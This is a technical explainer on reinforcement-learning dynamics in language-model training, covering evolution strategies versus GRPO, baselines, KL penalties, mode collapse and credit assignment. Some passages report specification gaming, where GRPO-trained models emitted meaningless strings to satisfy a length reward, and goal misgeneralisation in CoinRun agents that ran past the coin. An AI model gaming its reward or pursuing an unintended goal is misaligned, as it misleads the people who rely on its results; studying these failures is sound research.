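*Evolution Strategies at Scale* (Qiu, Gan and colleagues, 2025) applied hill climbing to all the parameters of language models with up to 8 billion, although researchers had long assumed that this would not work for models with billions of parameters. It used only 30 copies of the model per update, whereas earlier work had used 10,000 or more copies of far smaller networks. Each copy always produced its most probable token, so all the variation came from the parameters. The method saves memory because it does not need backpropagation, the procedure that computes gradients through a network. Small populations of copies may not be enough to train a model from scratch. *Evolution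 Strategies at the Hyperscale* (2025) reports that this requires large ones.

Evolution strategies can also train a model to report its own knowledge accurately. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (2026), the model answers a question in one prompt and a question about its own knowledge in another, and the reward depends on how the two answers relate. Backpropagation cannot connect the two prompts, but an evolution strategy needs only the combined score. A policy gradient could in principle also use that score, since it does not differentiate the reward.

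Comparisons with GRPO have given conflicting results. Three teams tested both methods on Countdown, a puzzle where the model combines given numbers to reach a target. *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs* (Abdi, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) repeated the comparison on two small models, and *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry* (Hoy, Wang and Pan, 2026) used a newer one.

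| Experiment | Model | Evolution strategy | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qiu and colleagues | Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 37.3% | 14.8% |
| Abdi and colleagues | Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 53.0% | 56.4% |
| Hoy and colleagues | Qwen3-4B | 78.6% | 74.5% |

GRPO scored 14.8% for one team and 56.4% for another on the same puzzle with the same model. Much of the lead that Qiu and colleagues reported for evolution strategies may therefore come from a poorly performing GRPO setup, although they tuned GRPO separately for each model. Abdi and colleagues compared the two methods on four tasks with two models, and GRPO scored higher in seven of the eight comparisons, usually by a few points. Evolution strategies work for training language models, but the evidence that they reach higher accuracy than GRPO is weak.

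### Which models each method favours

Trained models with similar scores can still differ greatly. A policy gradient method is designed to raise the expected return at the current parameters, while an evolution strategy is designed to raise the average return over a cloud of randomly perturbed models around them. Suppose one parameter setting scores 10 but drops to 0 under half of the perturbations, while another scores 7 under all of them. The first averages 5 across its cloud, so the evolution strategy's objective ranks the second higher. The policy gradient's objective ranks the first higher because it doesn't include the perturbations.

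Lehman and colleagues showed this in an artificial landscape with two parameters, where reward rises towards a peak but falls to zero in a small hole at the top. When the perturbations were large, the evolution strategy moved the centre of its cloud into the hole, because most of the cloud then lay on the high ring around it. The unperturbed model at the centre would earn zero reward if an engineer deployed it. With tiny perturbations, the cloud settled at the edge of the hole, as ordinary gradient-following did.

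They then trained networks of about 167,000 parameters to make a simulated humanoid walk, ten each with an evolution strategy, a genetic algorithm and TRPO, a policy-gradient method that preceded PPO. All the networks walked about equally well. To measure robustness, the team perturbed each network 1,000 times and divided the median score of the perturbed copies by the original's score. The evolution strategy's networks were significantly more robust than the others, partly because the test used perturbations of the same size as those in their training. However, the genetic algorithm's networks did worse even under the perturbations used in their own training, which were about nine times smaller. They were also less robust than TRPO's networks, whose training didn't randomly perturb the parameters at all. Trying out perturbed models is therefore not enough to produce robustness. In the genetic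 algorithm, a network survives if it scores well itself, even if slightly perturbed copies of it score badly.

*Evolution Strategies Converges to Finite Differences* (2020) questions how much this matters for large networks. Finite differences estimate a gradient by measuring the effect of tiny parameter changes. As the number of parameters grows, the estimates from evolution strategies and finite differences converge, and with small enough perturbations both approximate the policy gradient. But it is unclear whether the perturbations used on language models are small enough for this. In the experiment by Hoy and colleagues, each perturbed copy was about 95 units from the original in parameter space, whereas GRPO's entire training on Countdown moved the model by 1 unit. These distances don't settle the question, because moving in most directions hardly affects performance on the task.

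Qiu and colleagues suggest that the search for robustness also discourages specification gaming. They rewarded a model only for matching the length of a short correct answer. GRPO sometimes produced short strings of meaningless symbols when the penalty for drifting from the original model was weak or absent. The evolution strategy did not, even without a penalty. They argue that gamed solutions usually have poor solutions nearby, which lower the average reward. This is plausible, but they tested it on only one simple reward, and a trick that still worked after perturbation would keep its high average.

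Luck also leaves a mark on models trained with evolution strategies. Changing the parameters along a direction that doesn't affect the task should have no consequences, but the copies that moved one way will score slightly better by chance. The update follows them. These steps cancel on average, but like a drunkard's walk they still carry the model away from its starting point. Hoy and colleagues derived the expected distance:

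distance² = step size² × number of updates × number of parameters / number of copies

With a step size of 0.00075, 100 updates, 4 billion parameters and 30 copies, random drift alone should move the model about 87 units. The measured distance was 87.3, so nearly all the movement was random drift.

The drift can damage skills that the reward does not cover. Training on four tasks in turn with the evolution strategy lowered the model's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, from 77.5% to 73.8%, while training with GRPO raised it to 78.3%. But on a test of instruction-following, the score rose 2.2 points with the evolution strategy and fell 1.3 with GRPO. Abdi and colleagues found that performance on an older task kept falling after progress on Countdown had stopped, eventually by about 10%. An evolution strategy favours models that still do well on the rewarded task when their weights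 are disturbed, but this does not directly protect other abilities.

### Judging changes in a single life

The methods above can test a model repeatedly under similar conditions. *On Learning How to Learn Learning Strategies* (Schmidhuber, 1994) considers a learner that runs only once, without resets. The learner occasionally changes its own policy and saves the old one. Later it checks whether it has earned more reward per unit of time since the change than before, and restores the old policy if it has not.

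Schmidhuber, Zhao and Wiering (1997), in *Shifting Inductive Bias with Success-Story Algorithm, Adaptive Levin Search, and Incremental Self-Improvement*, set out the full procedure. If R(t) is the total reward up to time t, and the surviving changes happened at times t1 and t2, then after each check:

R(t)/t < [R(t) − R(t1)]/(t − t1) < [R(t) − R(t2)]/(t − t2)

Suppose a learner earns a reward of 100 in its first 100 steps, makes change A, earns 75 in the next 50 steps, makes change B, and earns 60 in the 50 after that. At step 200, its reward rate since B is 60/50 = 1.2, and its rate since A is 135/100 = 1.35. Because the rate since B is lower, the learner restores the policy it had before B. It then compares A's 1.35 with the lifetime rate of 235/200 = 1.175 and keeps A. A's rate also includes reward earned after later changes, so a change can survive because it makes future learning easier.

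The learner judges each change by only one stretch of experience, so good luck can preserve a useless change until a later check, and bad luck can erase a good one. *The Credit Assignment Problem*, an essay by the AI researcher Abram Demski, compares the learner to someone who responds to a rough period in life with amnesia, forgetting everything since some point before it began.

Demski also gives a counterexample, in which the time t is subtracted from the reward at each step of any environment. The best actions stay the same, but the reward keeps falling. If a change at time t′ adds g to every later reward, the average penalty is t′/2 before the change and (t + t′)/2 after it. The difference is t/2, so the change survives a check at time t only if g exceeds t/2. An improvement of 5, for example, fails every check after step 10. The learner eventually loses any fixed improvement, however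 large. If the environment added t instead, even harmful changes could survive.

The problem comes from comparing different periods. If an evolution strategy scored all its copies at the same moment, the penalty would lower every score equally and cancel out. The penalty would also leave a policy gradient's average update unchanged, by the baseline proof, although the updates would become noisier unless a baseline followed the decline. Schmidhuber and colleagues acknowledge that no scheme can guarantee steadily rising reward in every environment. Demski still regards their scheme as progress, because it does not require the world to return to the same situations.

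### Where the direction of improvement comes from

Demski uses these difficulties to support a broader claim, which he calls intuitive and conjectural. To learn, a system needs a direction of change that is more likely than not to be an improvement. In prediction, every observation provides one. If a forecaster gave rain a probability of 30% and it rained, a higher number would have been better. When a learner acts and receives a reward of 0.6, the reward doesn't show which action earned it or what the alternatives would have earned, so the learner has no basis for deciding whether to repeat what it did. Demski concludes that learning to act has to take its direction from something else, usually a learned prediction of value such as a critic. He makes an exception for evolution, which selects by reproductive success, but in artificial evolution someone still has to choose what to select for.

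Readers commenting on an earlier version raised policy gradients, which seem to refute the claim. Demski grants that policy gradient methods can follow the gradient without a model or even a baseline. Crediting every earlier action will strengthen some bad ones, but these mistakes cancel on average. In his view, this approach makes the estimates much noisier and requires assuming that the learner returns to the same situation repeatedly. He says he is unsure which assumptions are essential.

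The derivation of REINFORCE supports much of this, because its estimates are right only on average. Demski's objection is therefore strongest for a learner that gets only one run through its environment. He calls it cheating to rely on a simulator that can run a policy many times, because the simulator is already a good model of the environment. Language-model training has a similar advantage, because the program can restart a prompt any number of times. When GRPO samples eight answers to the same question, the program has the rewards for seven alternatives to each answer.

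## Which actions gain probability, and how far

The update raises the probability of some answers to a prompt, depending on how their rewards compare with those of the other answers sampled. The size of the increase also depends on how probable each answer already was. An excellent answer that the policy almost never gives can gain less probability from training than a mediocre one that it gives very often.

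### Probability times advantage

Take a policy with one logit for each action in a single situation. When it samples action i, the update changes logit i by (r(i) − b)(1 − p(i)), where b is the baseline and the step size is 1. When it samples some other action k, the update changes logit i by −(r(k) − b)p(i), because the probabilities have to add up to 1. Weighting each case by how often it occurs gives the average change in logit i:

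p(i)[r(i) − b] − p(i)[average reward − b] = p(i)[r(i) − average reward]

The baseline cancels, as proved earlier, and the remaining bracket is the action's advantage. On average, each action's logit changes at a rate equal to the action's probability times its advantage. *Neural Replicator Dynamics* (Hennes, Morrill and colleagues, 2019) derives the same rule and traces several weaknesses of policy gradients to the probability factor.

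Suppose a policy can answer a prompt in three ways. It gives answer A 90% of the time for a reward of 0.5, B 9% of the time for 0.4, and C 1% of the time for 1.0. The average reward is 0.496.

| Answer | Probability | Advantage | Rate of change of logit | Rate of change of probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | +0.004 | +0.0036 | +0.00098 |
| B | 0.09 | −0.096 | −0.0086 | −0.00100 |
| C | 0.01 | +0.504 | +0.0050 | +0.00003 |

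C has 126 times the advantage of A, but its logit rises only 1.4 times as fast. The softmax multiplies by each action's probability a second time, so A gains probability about 39 times as fast as C. A gets nearly all the probability that B loses, although A is only slightly better than average.

These are averages, and a real run may never sample C. The chance that none of 100 rollouts samples C is 0.99^100, or 37%. A group of eight answers has a 7.7% chance of containing C.

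### The natural gradient

An ordinary gradient step measures its size by how far the parameters move. The natural gradient measures it by how much the action probabilities change, and for a table of logits this removes the factor p(i). Each logit then moves at the rate of its advantage alone, so C's logit rises 126 times as fast as A's. The probabilities follow:

rate of change of p(i) = p(i)[r(i) − average reward]

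Biologists call this the replicator equation. It describes a population in which each type grows or shrinks according to how its reproductive success compares with the average. In the example, C would gain probability at a rate of 0.0050 and A at 0.0036. These rates match the table's logit column because both are probability times advantage.

Hennes and colleagues illustrated how the extra factor slows learning with the game of matching pennies, in which a player wins 1 by choosing the same side of a coin as the opponent and otherwise loses 1. They added a third action that always lost. The opponent played heads for the first 40% of the rounds and tails after that. The learner saw the reward of every action in every round, so it didn't need to try an action to learn its reward. Even so, the policy-gradient learner's total reward fell behind that of the best fixed action by an amount that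 grew in proportion to the length of the game. By the time the opponent switched, tails had become so improbable that its logit rose very slowly. A method that adds each action's reward directly to its logit never fell behind by more than a constant amount.

Removing the factor is riskier when the learner sees only the reward of the action it tried. A sampled natural-gradient update then has to divide the error by the action's probability to be right on average. Morrill, Bowling and colleagues (2022) point out in *Interpolating Between Softmax Policy Gradient and Neural Replicator Dynamics* that this division cancels in the ordinary update but not in the natural-gradient (replicator) update, which makes the latter much noisier. If the policy happens to try C once, the ordinary update raises its logit by about 0.5. The natural-gradient update raises it by 0.504/0.01, or about 50, which would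 make C practically certain after one attempt. That would be a good result for C, but a poor answer that happened to earn a high reward once would get the same boost.

### How a low baseline traps a learner

Learning can proceed differently under two baselines that give the same average update. Chung, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond variance reduction*, separated this effect from that of noise by comparing pairs of baselines equally far above and below the one that minimizes the variance of the update. Because the variance is a quadratic function of the baseline, both baselines in a pair produce equally noisy updates.

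Their first test had three actions with rewards of 1, 0.7 and 0, and the policy started out choosing the worst one about 88% of the time. They ran the sampled natural gradient 15 times with each baseline. Every run ended at the best action when the baseline was 0.5 above the least noisy one. Some runs settled permanently on the action worth 0.7 when they used the least noisy baseline or one 0.5 below it.

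A low baseline makes most errors positive, so the update makes almost any action the policy tries more probable. The policy then repeats that action and strengthens it further, which Chung and colleagues call committal behaviour. A high baseline makes most errors negative, so the action just tried becomes less probable and the alternatives gain probability. In a second test, with rewards of 1 and 0 and a baseline of −1, even the action with reward 0 had an error of +1. Between 5% and 22% of 100 runs converged to that action, with higher rates at larger step sizes.

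Whether a learner can stay stuck on one action forever depends on how fast its chance of trying another falls. Suppose that chance is 1/t on attempt t, starting from the second attempt. The chance that it hasn't tried another action by attempt T is ½ × ⅔ × ¾ and so on, which equals 1/T. This approaches zero as T grows, so the learner will eventually try something else. If the chance on each attempt is instead 1/t², the product approaches one half, so the learner has a 50% chance of repeating the same action forever.

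Mei and colleagues (2023) showed in *The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization* that the baseline determines which side of this boundary the natural gradient falls on. If all rewards are positive and there is no baseline, repeating an action makes the alternatives' probability shrink exponentially, so a learner can get stuck on that action permanently. If the baseline is the policy's true expected reward, their probability shrinks no faster than about 1/t, because the baseline reduces the error. In the example above, A's reward of 0.5 produces an error of 0.5 without a baseline but only 0.004 with one, since a policy that nearly always answers A has an expected reward close to A's. Lower variance cannot explain the difference, because the variance of the natural-gradient update can grow without limit in both cases.

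Their guarantee gives little indication of how long a policy takes to escape a suboptimal action. In one simulation with 20 actions and very noisy rewards, the best action had an expected reward of 0.97, and the policy began with a probability of 0.88 on an action with an expected reward of 0.95. It took about 8 million updates to find the best action. The proof also assumes access to the policy's true expected reward, which a critic only estimates. If the critic's estimate starts at zero in a task with positive rewards, the baseline is low during the policy's first choices, until the estimate catches up.

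These results are milder for the ordinary gradient, which engineers mostly use to train language models, than for the natural gradient. Chung and colleagues proved that the ordinary gradient eventually reaches the better action in the two-action case, but found that it could stay near the worse one for a very long time. With the natural gradient, the same problem appeared in a larger task, where a simulated agent had to cross a grid of four rooms, passing goals worth 0.3 and 0.6 to reach one worth 1. When the baseline was 1 below the one that gives the least noisy updates, the agent settled on behaviour that reached no goal. Chung and colleagues suggest drawing some samples from a separate policy that keeps trying every action, and they proved that this prevents the learner from getting stuck if the updates correct for the different sampling rates.

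### Giving rare successes more weight

Osband (2026), in *Delightful Policy Gradient*, changes the update itself. His method multiplies each action's update by a weight between 0 and 1:

weight = sigmoid(advantage × surprisal)

An action's surprisal is −log p(action), which is large for improbable actions. The sigmoid function turns any number into one between 0 and 1. A rare success gets a weight near 1, a rare failure gets one near 0, and common actions get about one half. Osband argues that a rare success is a discovery, while making a rare failure even less likely achieves little because the policy already avoids it.

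For the three answers above, the weights are 0.50 for A, 0.44 for B and 0.91 for C. With these weights, C's logit rises on average at a rate of about 0.0046 and A's falls slightly, so the log of the ratio of C's probability to A's grows about 3.5 times as fast as before. The correction is still modest, and it doesn't help an answer that the policy never samples.

Osband also argues that policy gradients weight prompts badly. If correct answers get a reward of 1 and there is no baseline, the average update for each prompt is p∇log p, where p is the probability of the correct answer. Supervised training on the correct answer uses ∇log p, without the factor p. Compared with supervised training, policy gradients therefore give little weight to prompts on which the model usually fails. The size of the update also depends on ∇log p, which is close to zero when p is 0.99. With two possible answers,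 the average update to the correct logit is 0.99 × 0.01, or about 0.01, for an image the classifier gets right 99% of the time, and 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 for one it gets right half the time. Osband's claim that the classifier gives more of its gradient to the easier image is therefore true only of the weight p.

The method has shown encouraging results in small experiments. When a model learned to recognise handwritten digits and was told only whether each guess was right, the method closed about half the gap between policy gradients and supervised training, averaged over 100 runs. It still beat policy gradients when they used the exact gradient, so the gain did not come only from less noise. In 28 simulated control tasks with three runs each, it was never the worst of the methods compared. Osband leaves open whether the method always converges and whether it helps in large-scale training of language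 models.

### From a small difference to near certainty

With only two actions, the average update widens the gap between the better action's logit and the other's at a rate of 2dp(1 − p), where d is the difference in reward and p is the better action's probability. This rate is positive for any p between 0 and 1, so the policy eventually becomes nearly certain to choose the better action whether d is 0.5 or 0.05, though it takes longer when d is smaller.

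The table gives the training time required with exact average updates when the policy starts at 50%. Training time is the number of updates multiplied by a small step size.

| Difference in reward | Gradient | To reach 90% | To reach 99% | To reach 99.9% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Ordinary | 13 | 108 | 1,013 |
| 0.5 | Natural | 4.4 | 9.2 | 13.8 |
| 0.05 | Ordinary | 133 | 1,082 | 10,128 |
| 0.05 | Natural | 44 | 92 | 138 |

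Under the ordinary gradient, the factor p(1 − p) slows progress near certainty, so each tenfold reduction in the failure rate takes roughly ten times as long as the one before. It slows progress equally near zero, so climbing from 1% to 50% takes as long as climbing from 50% to 99%. The natural gradient widens the gap at a constant rate d. Under both methods, the probability keeps rising toward certainty.

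Alex Turner, an AI alignment researcher, regards this as a flaw. In his example, a language model completes "We had a" with either "wedding", which earns a reward of 1, or "party", which earns 0.5. The two words start out equally likely. The critic starts at 0 and has a learning rate of 1, so after each update its estimate equals the last reward. A simplified policy update adds the whole error to the logit of the chosen word.

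On the first attempt the model writes "wedding" and the error is 1. Then it writes "party", and the error is −0.5 because the critic now predicts 1. Another "party" gives an error of 0, and the next "wedding" gives +0.5. As the critic's estimate rises and falls, the unchanged reward for "wedding" keeps producing positive errors, and the probability of "wedding" approaches 1.

Turner would prefer a given reward to produce a limited amount of change. He proposed replacing the critic's estimate for the situation with an estimate for the situation and the chosen action together:

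action-conditioned error = r + gV(next) − Q(now, action)

Q is a separate prediction for each action, and it starts at 0 here. V(next) is also 0, because the response ends after one word.

| Word | Ordinary error | P(wedding) afterwards | Action-conditioned error | P(wedding) afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| wedding | 1 | 0.73 | 1 | 0.73 |
| party | −0.5 | 0.82 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| party | 0 | 0.82 | 0 | 0.62 |
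| wedding | 0.5 | 0.88 | 0 | 0.62 |

Once Q has learned both rewards, the errors vanish and the policy stops at 62% "wedding", the softmax of the two rewards. With a slower predictor, the errors shrink gradually, and the errors for each action add up to its reward minus its starting prediction, divided by the predictor's learning rate. A lower learning rate therefore moves the policy further. At a rate of 0.1, the final logit gap would be 5 instead of 0.5, and "wedding" would end up at 99.3%.

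Under Turner's rule, the trained policy depends as much on how wrong the initial predictions were as on the rewards. If Q began with the correct rewards, the policy would never learn, as with the action-dependent baseline described earlier. The rule is designed to use this effect to end learning.

### Objections to the action-conditioned error

The swinging estimate does not cause the collapse, as readers of the proposal pointed out. The critic's estimate swings because its learning rate is 1, and it would not swing if it always equaled the true expected reward. Even then, "wedding" would have a positive advantage of 0.5(1 − p) at every probability p below 1. Turner replied that his rule converges even with a constant learning rate, which is correct but does not show that collapse requires the swinging.

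Always writing "wedding" maximizes expected reward, so that policy exactly solves the problem the designers posed. One reader asked why anyone who knew that ice cream was better than a slap in the face would want to sometimes choose the slap. Turner replied that he sees reward as a tool for shaping the computations inside a network, which can be applied too often, and not as a statement of what is best. The disagreement is partly about how far the designers trust the reward. Near certainty is a success if the reward measures exactly what they want, but a difference of 0.05 hardly justifies giving up every alternative if the reward is a tired person's rough rating.

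The simplified policy update also omits a factor of 1 minus the chosen word's probability. A true policy-gradient step multiplies the error by this factor, which makes steps small when the policy repeats a choice it was already nearly certain of. With an exact critic, the omission cancels out on average, so it does not explain the collapse. It matters more for the proposed remedy, the action-conditioned rule. With the factor restored, that rule ends at 57% "wedding" if the model tries "wedding" first and 68% if it tries "party" first, compared with 62% under the simplified update.

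Michael Einhorn tested the rule on a small three-layer transformer, the type of network used in language models. The model played a repeated prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move, with payoffs that made alternating between cooperating and defecting the best strategy. With PPO, the model quickly learned to alternate almost every time. With the action-conditioned error, the probability of alternating rose above 0.9 early on, then fell to an average of about 0.7 across ten runs after 10,000 rounds of training. Individual runs differed a good deal.

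The policy did not collapse, but it did not settle on the predicted mixture either. With a second set of payoffs, the probabilities drifted past the softmax values towards equal shares, and Turner and Einhorn tentatively think the policy was becoming uniform. That would be a serious defect, because a uniform policy retains nothing it learned from the rewards. One possible reason is that once the predictions are accurate, only random errors remain, and nothing corrects the drift they cause. Einhorn did not get to compare the methods on pretrained language models, and Turner has since said that he blames human-feedback training less than he once did for making models repetitive.

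### Where the KL penalty stops

A more established way to stop short of certainty is the penalty for drifting from the original model, which engineers often include in training from human feedback. It usually takes the form of the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, the average of log[p(i)/p0(i)] over the policy's own choices, where p0 is the starting policy. Training then maximises:

average reward − β × average of log[p(i)/p0(i)]

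The number β sets the strength of the penalty. At the maximum, moving a little probability from one action to another must make no difference, so the derivative with respect to each p(i) has to be the same:

r(i) − β log[p(i)/p0(i)] − β = constant

Solving for p(i) gives:

p(i) = p0(i) × exp(r(i)/β) / Z

Z is the sum that makes the probabilities add up to 1. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that this solution is unique. The ratio between two actions' probabilities is their starting ratio multiplied by exp(difference in reward/β). With β = 0.1, a difference of 0.5 multiplies the odds by e⁵, or about 148, which takes "wedding" from 50% to 99.3%. The action-conditioned error reached the same endpoint with a learning rate of 0.1, and in that simplified setting the two formulas coincide when the predictions start at 0. However, the KL penalty keeps pulling the policy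 towards this distribution, while the action-conditioned error stops changing the policy at that endpoint.

The earlier policy with three answers shows how strongly the result depends on β.

| β | A (reward 0.5) | B (reward 0.4) | C (reward 1.0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | 90% | 9% | 1% |
| 0.5 | 89.9% | 7.4% | 2.7% |
| 0.1 | 37.2% | 1.4% | 61.4% |
| 0.05 | 0.4% | 0.006% | 99.6% |

At the optimum, the reward minus the penalty is the same for every action. With β = 0.1, it is about 0.588 for A, B and C. If the baseline equals this value, all the prediction errors are 0, even though the raw rewards differ.

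*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* concludes that the penalty prevents collapse because every action keeps some probability. That probability can be tiny. With β = 0.05, the policy would give answer B about once in 18,000 attempts. The formula describes the best policy for the penalised objective, but training may stop well before reaching it. At the start, C still comes up only once in a hundred rollouts, so the policy has to sample it before the penalty's optimum is of any use.

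Keeping the action probabilities spread out does not guarantee varied results either. *When Policy Entropy Constraint Fails* (2026) studies image generators whose randomness at each step is fixed in advance. Their policy's entropy, a standard measure of how spread out its choices are, therefore stays constant during training, but the images still become more alike.

### When several answers are equally good

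Many tasks have more than one good answer. For example, a chemist looking for drug candidates wants many promising molecules, so a model that always proposes the same one is of little help. Under the replicator equation, if two actions have equal rewards, the ratio of their probabilities stays the same. *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (2026) notes that the ordinary gradient does not preserve this ratio.

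Suppose two correct answers start at 50% and 30%, and a wrong one starts at 20%. The correct answers have the same advantage, but the first one's logit rises faster because that answer is more probable. By the time the wrong answer has fallen to 0.5%, exact updates have brought the correct ones to 83% and 17%. The natural gradient would have left them at about 62% and 37%. If training continues, the first answer's share approaches 100%, even though both correct answers earn the same reward. The same arithmetic would apply to two motives that earned equal reward.

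Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, made this the basis of a general claim, that training on expected reward inevitably narrows a policy to a few outcomes. Their theorem states the rate at which the log of the ratio between two outcomes changes:

rate of change of log[p(i)/p(j)] = p(i) × advantage(i) − p(j) × advantage(j)

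This follows from the rule that logits move at probability times advantage. In the paper's abstract, the log ratio instead changes in proportion to the difference in reward under any algorithm, which matches the natural gradient but not the paper's theorem.

"Inevitable" is also too strong, because if every outcome has the same reward, every advantage is 0 and so is the average update. Earlier work cited by Mei and colleagues had shown that when one action is strictly best, exact softmax gradients eventually lead to it. This contradicts Sinha and colleagues' claim that the starting values of probability times advantage determine which action comes to dominate. Sinha and colleagues also say that their equation holds with a KL penalty as long as the objective remains expected return, but adding the penalty changes the objective. At the new optimum, the probabilities of equally rewarded answers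 have the same ratio as at the start.

Their experiments are better evidence that collapse happens in practice. In one, an agent trained with GRPO moved across a grid to either of two endpoints with equal rewards, one reachable by 35 paths and the other by 7. The agent reached both early in training but eventually went to the one with 35 paths nearly 100% of the time, even with a bonus for keeping its choices random. A similar imbalance may arise in a language model when one correct answer can be worded in many more ways than another.

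Their remedy, inverse probability scaling, divides each reward by how often that outcome occurred in the group. If all eight answers are correct, six of them the same and two of them a different solution, GRPO's errors are all 0. Scaling turns the rewards into 1/0.75 = 1.33 for the common solution and 1/0.25 = 4 for the rarer one. The average is 2, so the errors become −0.67 and +2, and the update shifts probability towards the rarer solution. The probabilities stop shifting when each outcome's probability is proportional to its reward, which would put "wedding" at two thirds and "party" at one third.

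Sinha and colleagues tested the trained language model on HypoSpace, a set of reasoning problems with many valid answers, and measured what share of those answers it produced.

| Task | GRPO | GRPO with inverse probability scaling |
|---|---|---|
| Causal graphs | 16.0% | 43.9% |
| 3D reconstruction | 31.6% | 90.0% |
| Boolean programs | 9.5% | 60.7% |

These gains are large and averaged over five runs, but they depend on the settings. For causal graphs, the team tried 15 combinations of group size and a cap on the scaling, and the highest share was 43.9%, with groups of 16. At the best cap, the share was 25.6% with groups of 32 and 42.2% with groups of 64. With groups of four, it was 17.6%, barely above GRPO.

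The method also needs outcomes to repeat so that it can count them, but *Density-Aware Reward Scaling* (2026) points out that exact repeats hardly ever occur when outcomes vary continuously. Another drawback of aiming for probabilities proportional to reward is that the result depends on where the reward scale starts. Adding 10 to both rewards would move "wedding" from 67% to 51%, but it would not change the policy gradient's average update or the KL optimum.

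*Using Reward Uncertainty to Induce Diverse Behaviour in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead trains sets of actions against a distribution of possible reward functions. A single answer may do badly under some of those functions, so the best policy for this objective can be a mixture of answers. The variety then comes from the designers' uncertainty about the reward, and the policy can keep more than one answer without falling short of its objective.

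## Which parts of the model an update changes

A reward prediction error is a single number, but the update uses it to compute a separate change for each of the network's parameters, which may number in the billions. The policy-gradient rule multiplies the error by each parameter's influence on the log-probability of the chosen action. A parameter that strongly influenced the action therefore changes a lot, even if it did not contribute to the reward.

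### One error for every parameter

For a single parameter w, the rule derived earlier reads:

change in w = step size × error × rate at which log p(chosen action) changes with w

A network consists of many small units, and most of its parameters are weights on the connections between them. For such a weight, the last factor is the sending unit's output multiplied by the effect of the receiving unit's input on the log-probability. A weight therefore changes only if the sending unit was active and the receiving unit affected the choice.

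Suppose a policy is equally likely to go right or stay, and two units feed the logit for going right. One has an output of 2 and the other an output of 0. The policy goes right, the error is +0.5 and the step size is 0.1. Raising the logit by a small amount raises the log-probability of going right by half that amount, because 1 − p = 0.5. The first unit's weight changes by 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 2 = 0.05, and the second unit's weight doesn't change because its output is 0.

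The active unit may respond to the colour of the background, while the silent one may detect what the designers reward. Repeated updates can correct this. If the background is the same colour whether or not going right is rewarded, the increases and decreases in the active unit's weight tend to cancel, but not if the colour and the reward always occur together. Turner's argument about which preferences a trained system develops starts from this kind of credit assignment.

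### How an update spreads

Parameters serve many situations at once, so an update made in one situation also changes the policy in others. For a small step, the change in the log-probability of action b in another situation is approximately:

step size × error × [∇log p(a, this situation) · ∇log p(b, other situation)]

Here a is the action that the policy took. The dot is the inner product, which multiplies the two gradients entry by entry and adds the results. This product is large and positive when the same parameters influence both choices in the same direction. If no parameter influences both, it is zero and the update has no effect on the other situation. If it is negative, reinforcing a makes b less likely.

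For example, suppose an agent can go to a spot or stay where it is. Its policy has two weights, one for each cue about the spot: whether the spot has a coin, and whether it is on the right side. The logit for going, relative to staying, is the sum of each cue's strength times its weight. Both weights start at 0, so the agent goes half the time. In training, both cues are present with a strength of 1. The agent goes, and the error is +0.5. With a step size of 1, each weight rises by 0.5 × 0.5 × 1 = 0.25.

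| Spot | Inner product of its cues with the trained spot's cues | Change in the logit for going |
|---|---|---|
| Coin, right side | 2 | +0.50 |
| Coin, left side | 1 | +0.25 |
| No coin, right side | 1 | +0.25 |
| No coin, left side | 0 | 0 |

The agent has become more likely to go to the two middle spots, though it has never visited either. In a deep network, the "cues" are the outputs of internal units, which earlier training has shaped. Reinforcement therefore spreads most readily between situations that the network already represents in similar ways, which may not be the ones a person would call similar.

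### Two cues that always appear together

If training continues with both cues always present, their weights stay equal. When the logit for going reaches 4, each weight is 2, and the agent goes to the trained spot 98% of the time. It would go to a coin on the left 88% of the time, and to an empty right side just as often. Although the reward was for the coin, nothing in the training record favours the coin over the right side.

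If the right side is twice as strong a cue, with a strength of 2, its weight grows twice as fast, because the gradient contains the strength as a factor. Its contribution to the logit is the weight times the strength, so it grows four times as fast. When the logit reaches 4, the right side contributes 3.2 and the coin 0.8. An agent choosing between a coin on the left and an empty right side would pick the empty side 92% of the time.

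The factor of four depends on the optimiser. Many training programs use Adam, which divides each parameter's update by the typical size of its recent gradients. Both weights would then grow at about the same rate, and the stronger cue's contribution would be only twice the weaker cue's.

The order of training also affects how much weight the coin gains. If the agent has learned to go right 98% of the time before any coins appear, the average update to the coin's weight starts at 0.98 × 0.02, or about 0.02, compared with 0.25 for an untrained agent. This resembles blocking in rats, although the coin still gains some weight because a softmax policy never becomes completely certain.

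### The coin at the end of the level

The best-known demonstration of this ambiguity uses CoinRun, a video game in which an agent runs past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents with PPO for 200 million steps on 100,000 computer-generated levels. The only reward was 10 for reaching the coin, which during training was always at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall. The team then moved the coin to random places in new levels. The agents still avoided obstacles competently, but they generally ran past the coin to the end of the level.

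Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation, meaning that the agent keeps its skills in a new setting but uses them for something other than the intended goal. It differs from specification gaming, where an agent earns a high reward through a solution the designers did not intend. Here the reward function was correct throughout, and an agent that runs past the coin earns no reward.

The agents often collected the coin anyway, because it lay in their path. In a follow-up, *CoinRun* (2023), a standard agent got the coin in 59.13% of levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. The small difference may come from better avoidance of monsters, lava and dead ends, according to the paper. A success rate of 59% on this test is therefore weak evidence that an agent pursues coins.

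When Langosco and colleagues separated the cues by placing the coin randomly in just 2% of the training levels, the agents became much more likely to go for it. The size of the updates suggests why so few levels were enough. Once an agent has mastered the ordinary levels, most of the remaining error comes from the rare exceptions. Suppose an agent gets the coin in 99.9% of ordinary levels, but in only 10% of those where the coin is elsewhere. The average update is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the chance of getting the coin, so the ordinary levels contribute 0.98 × 0.999 × 0.001, or about 0.001, and the others contribute 0.02 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.0018.

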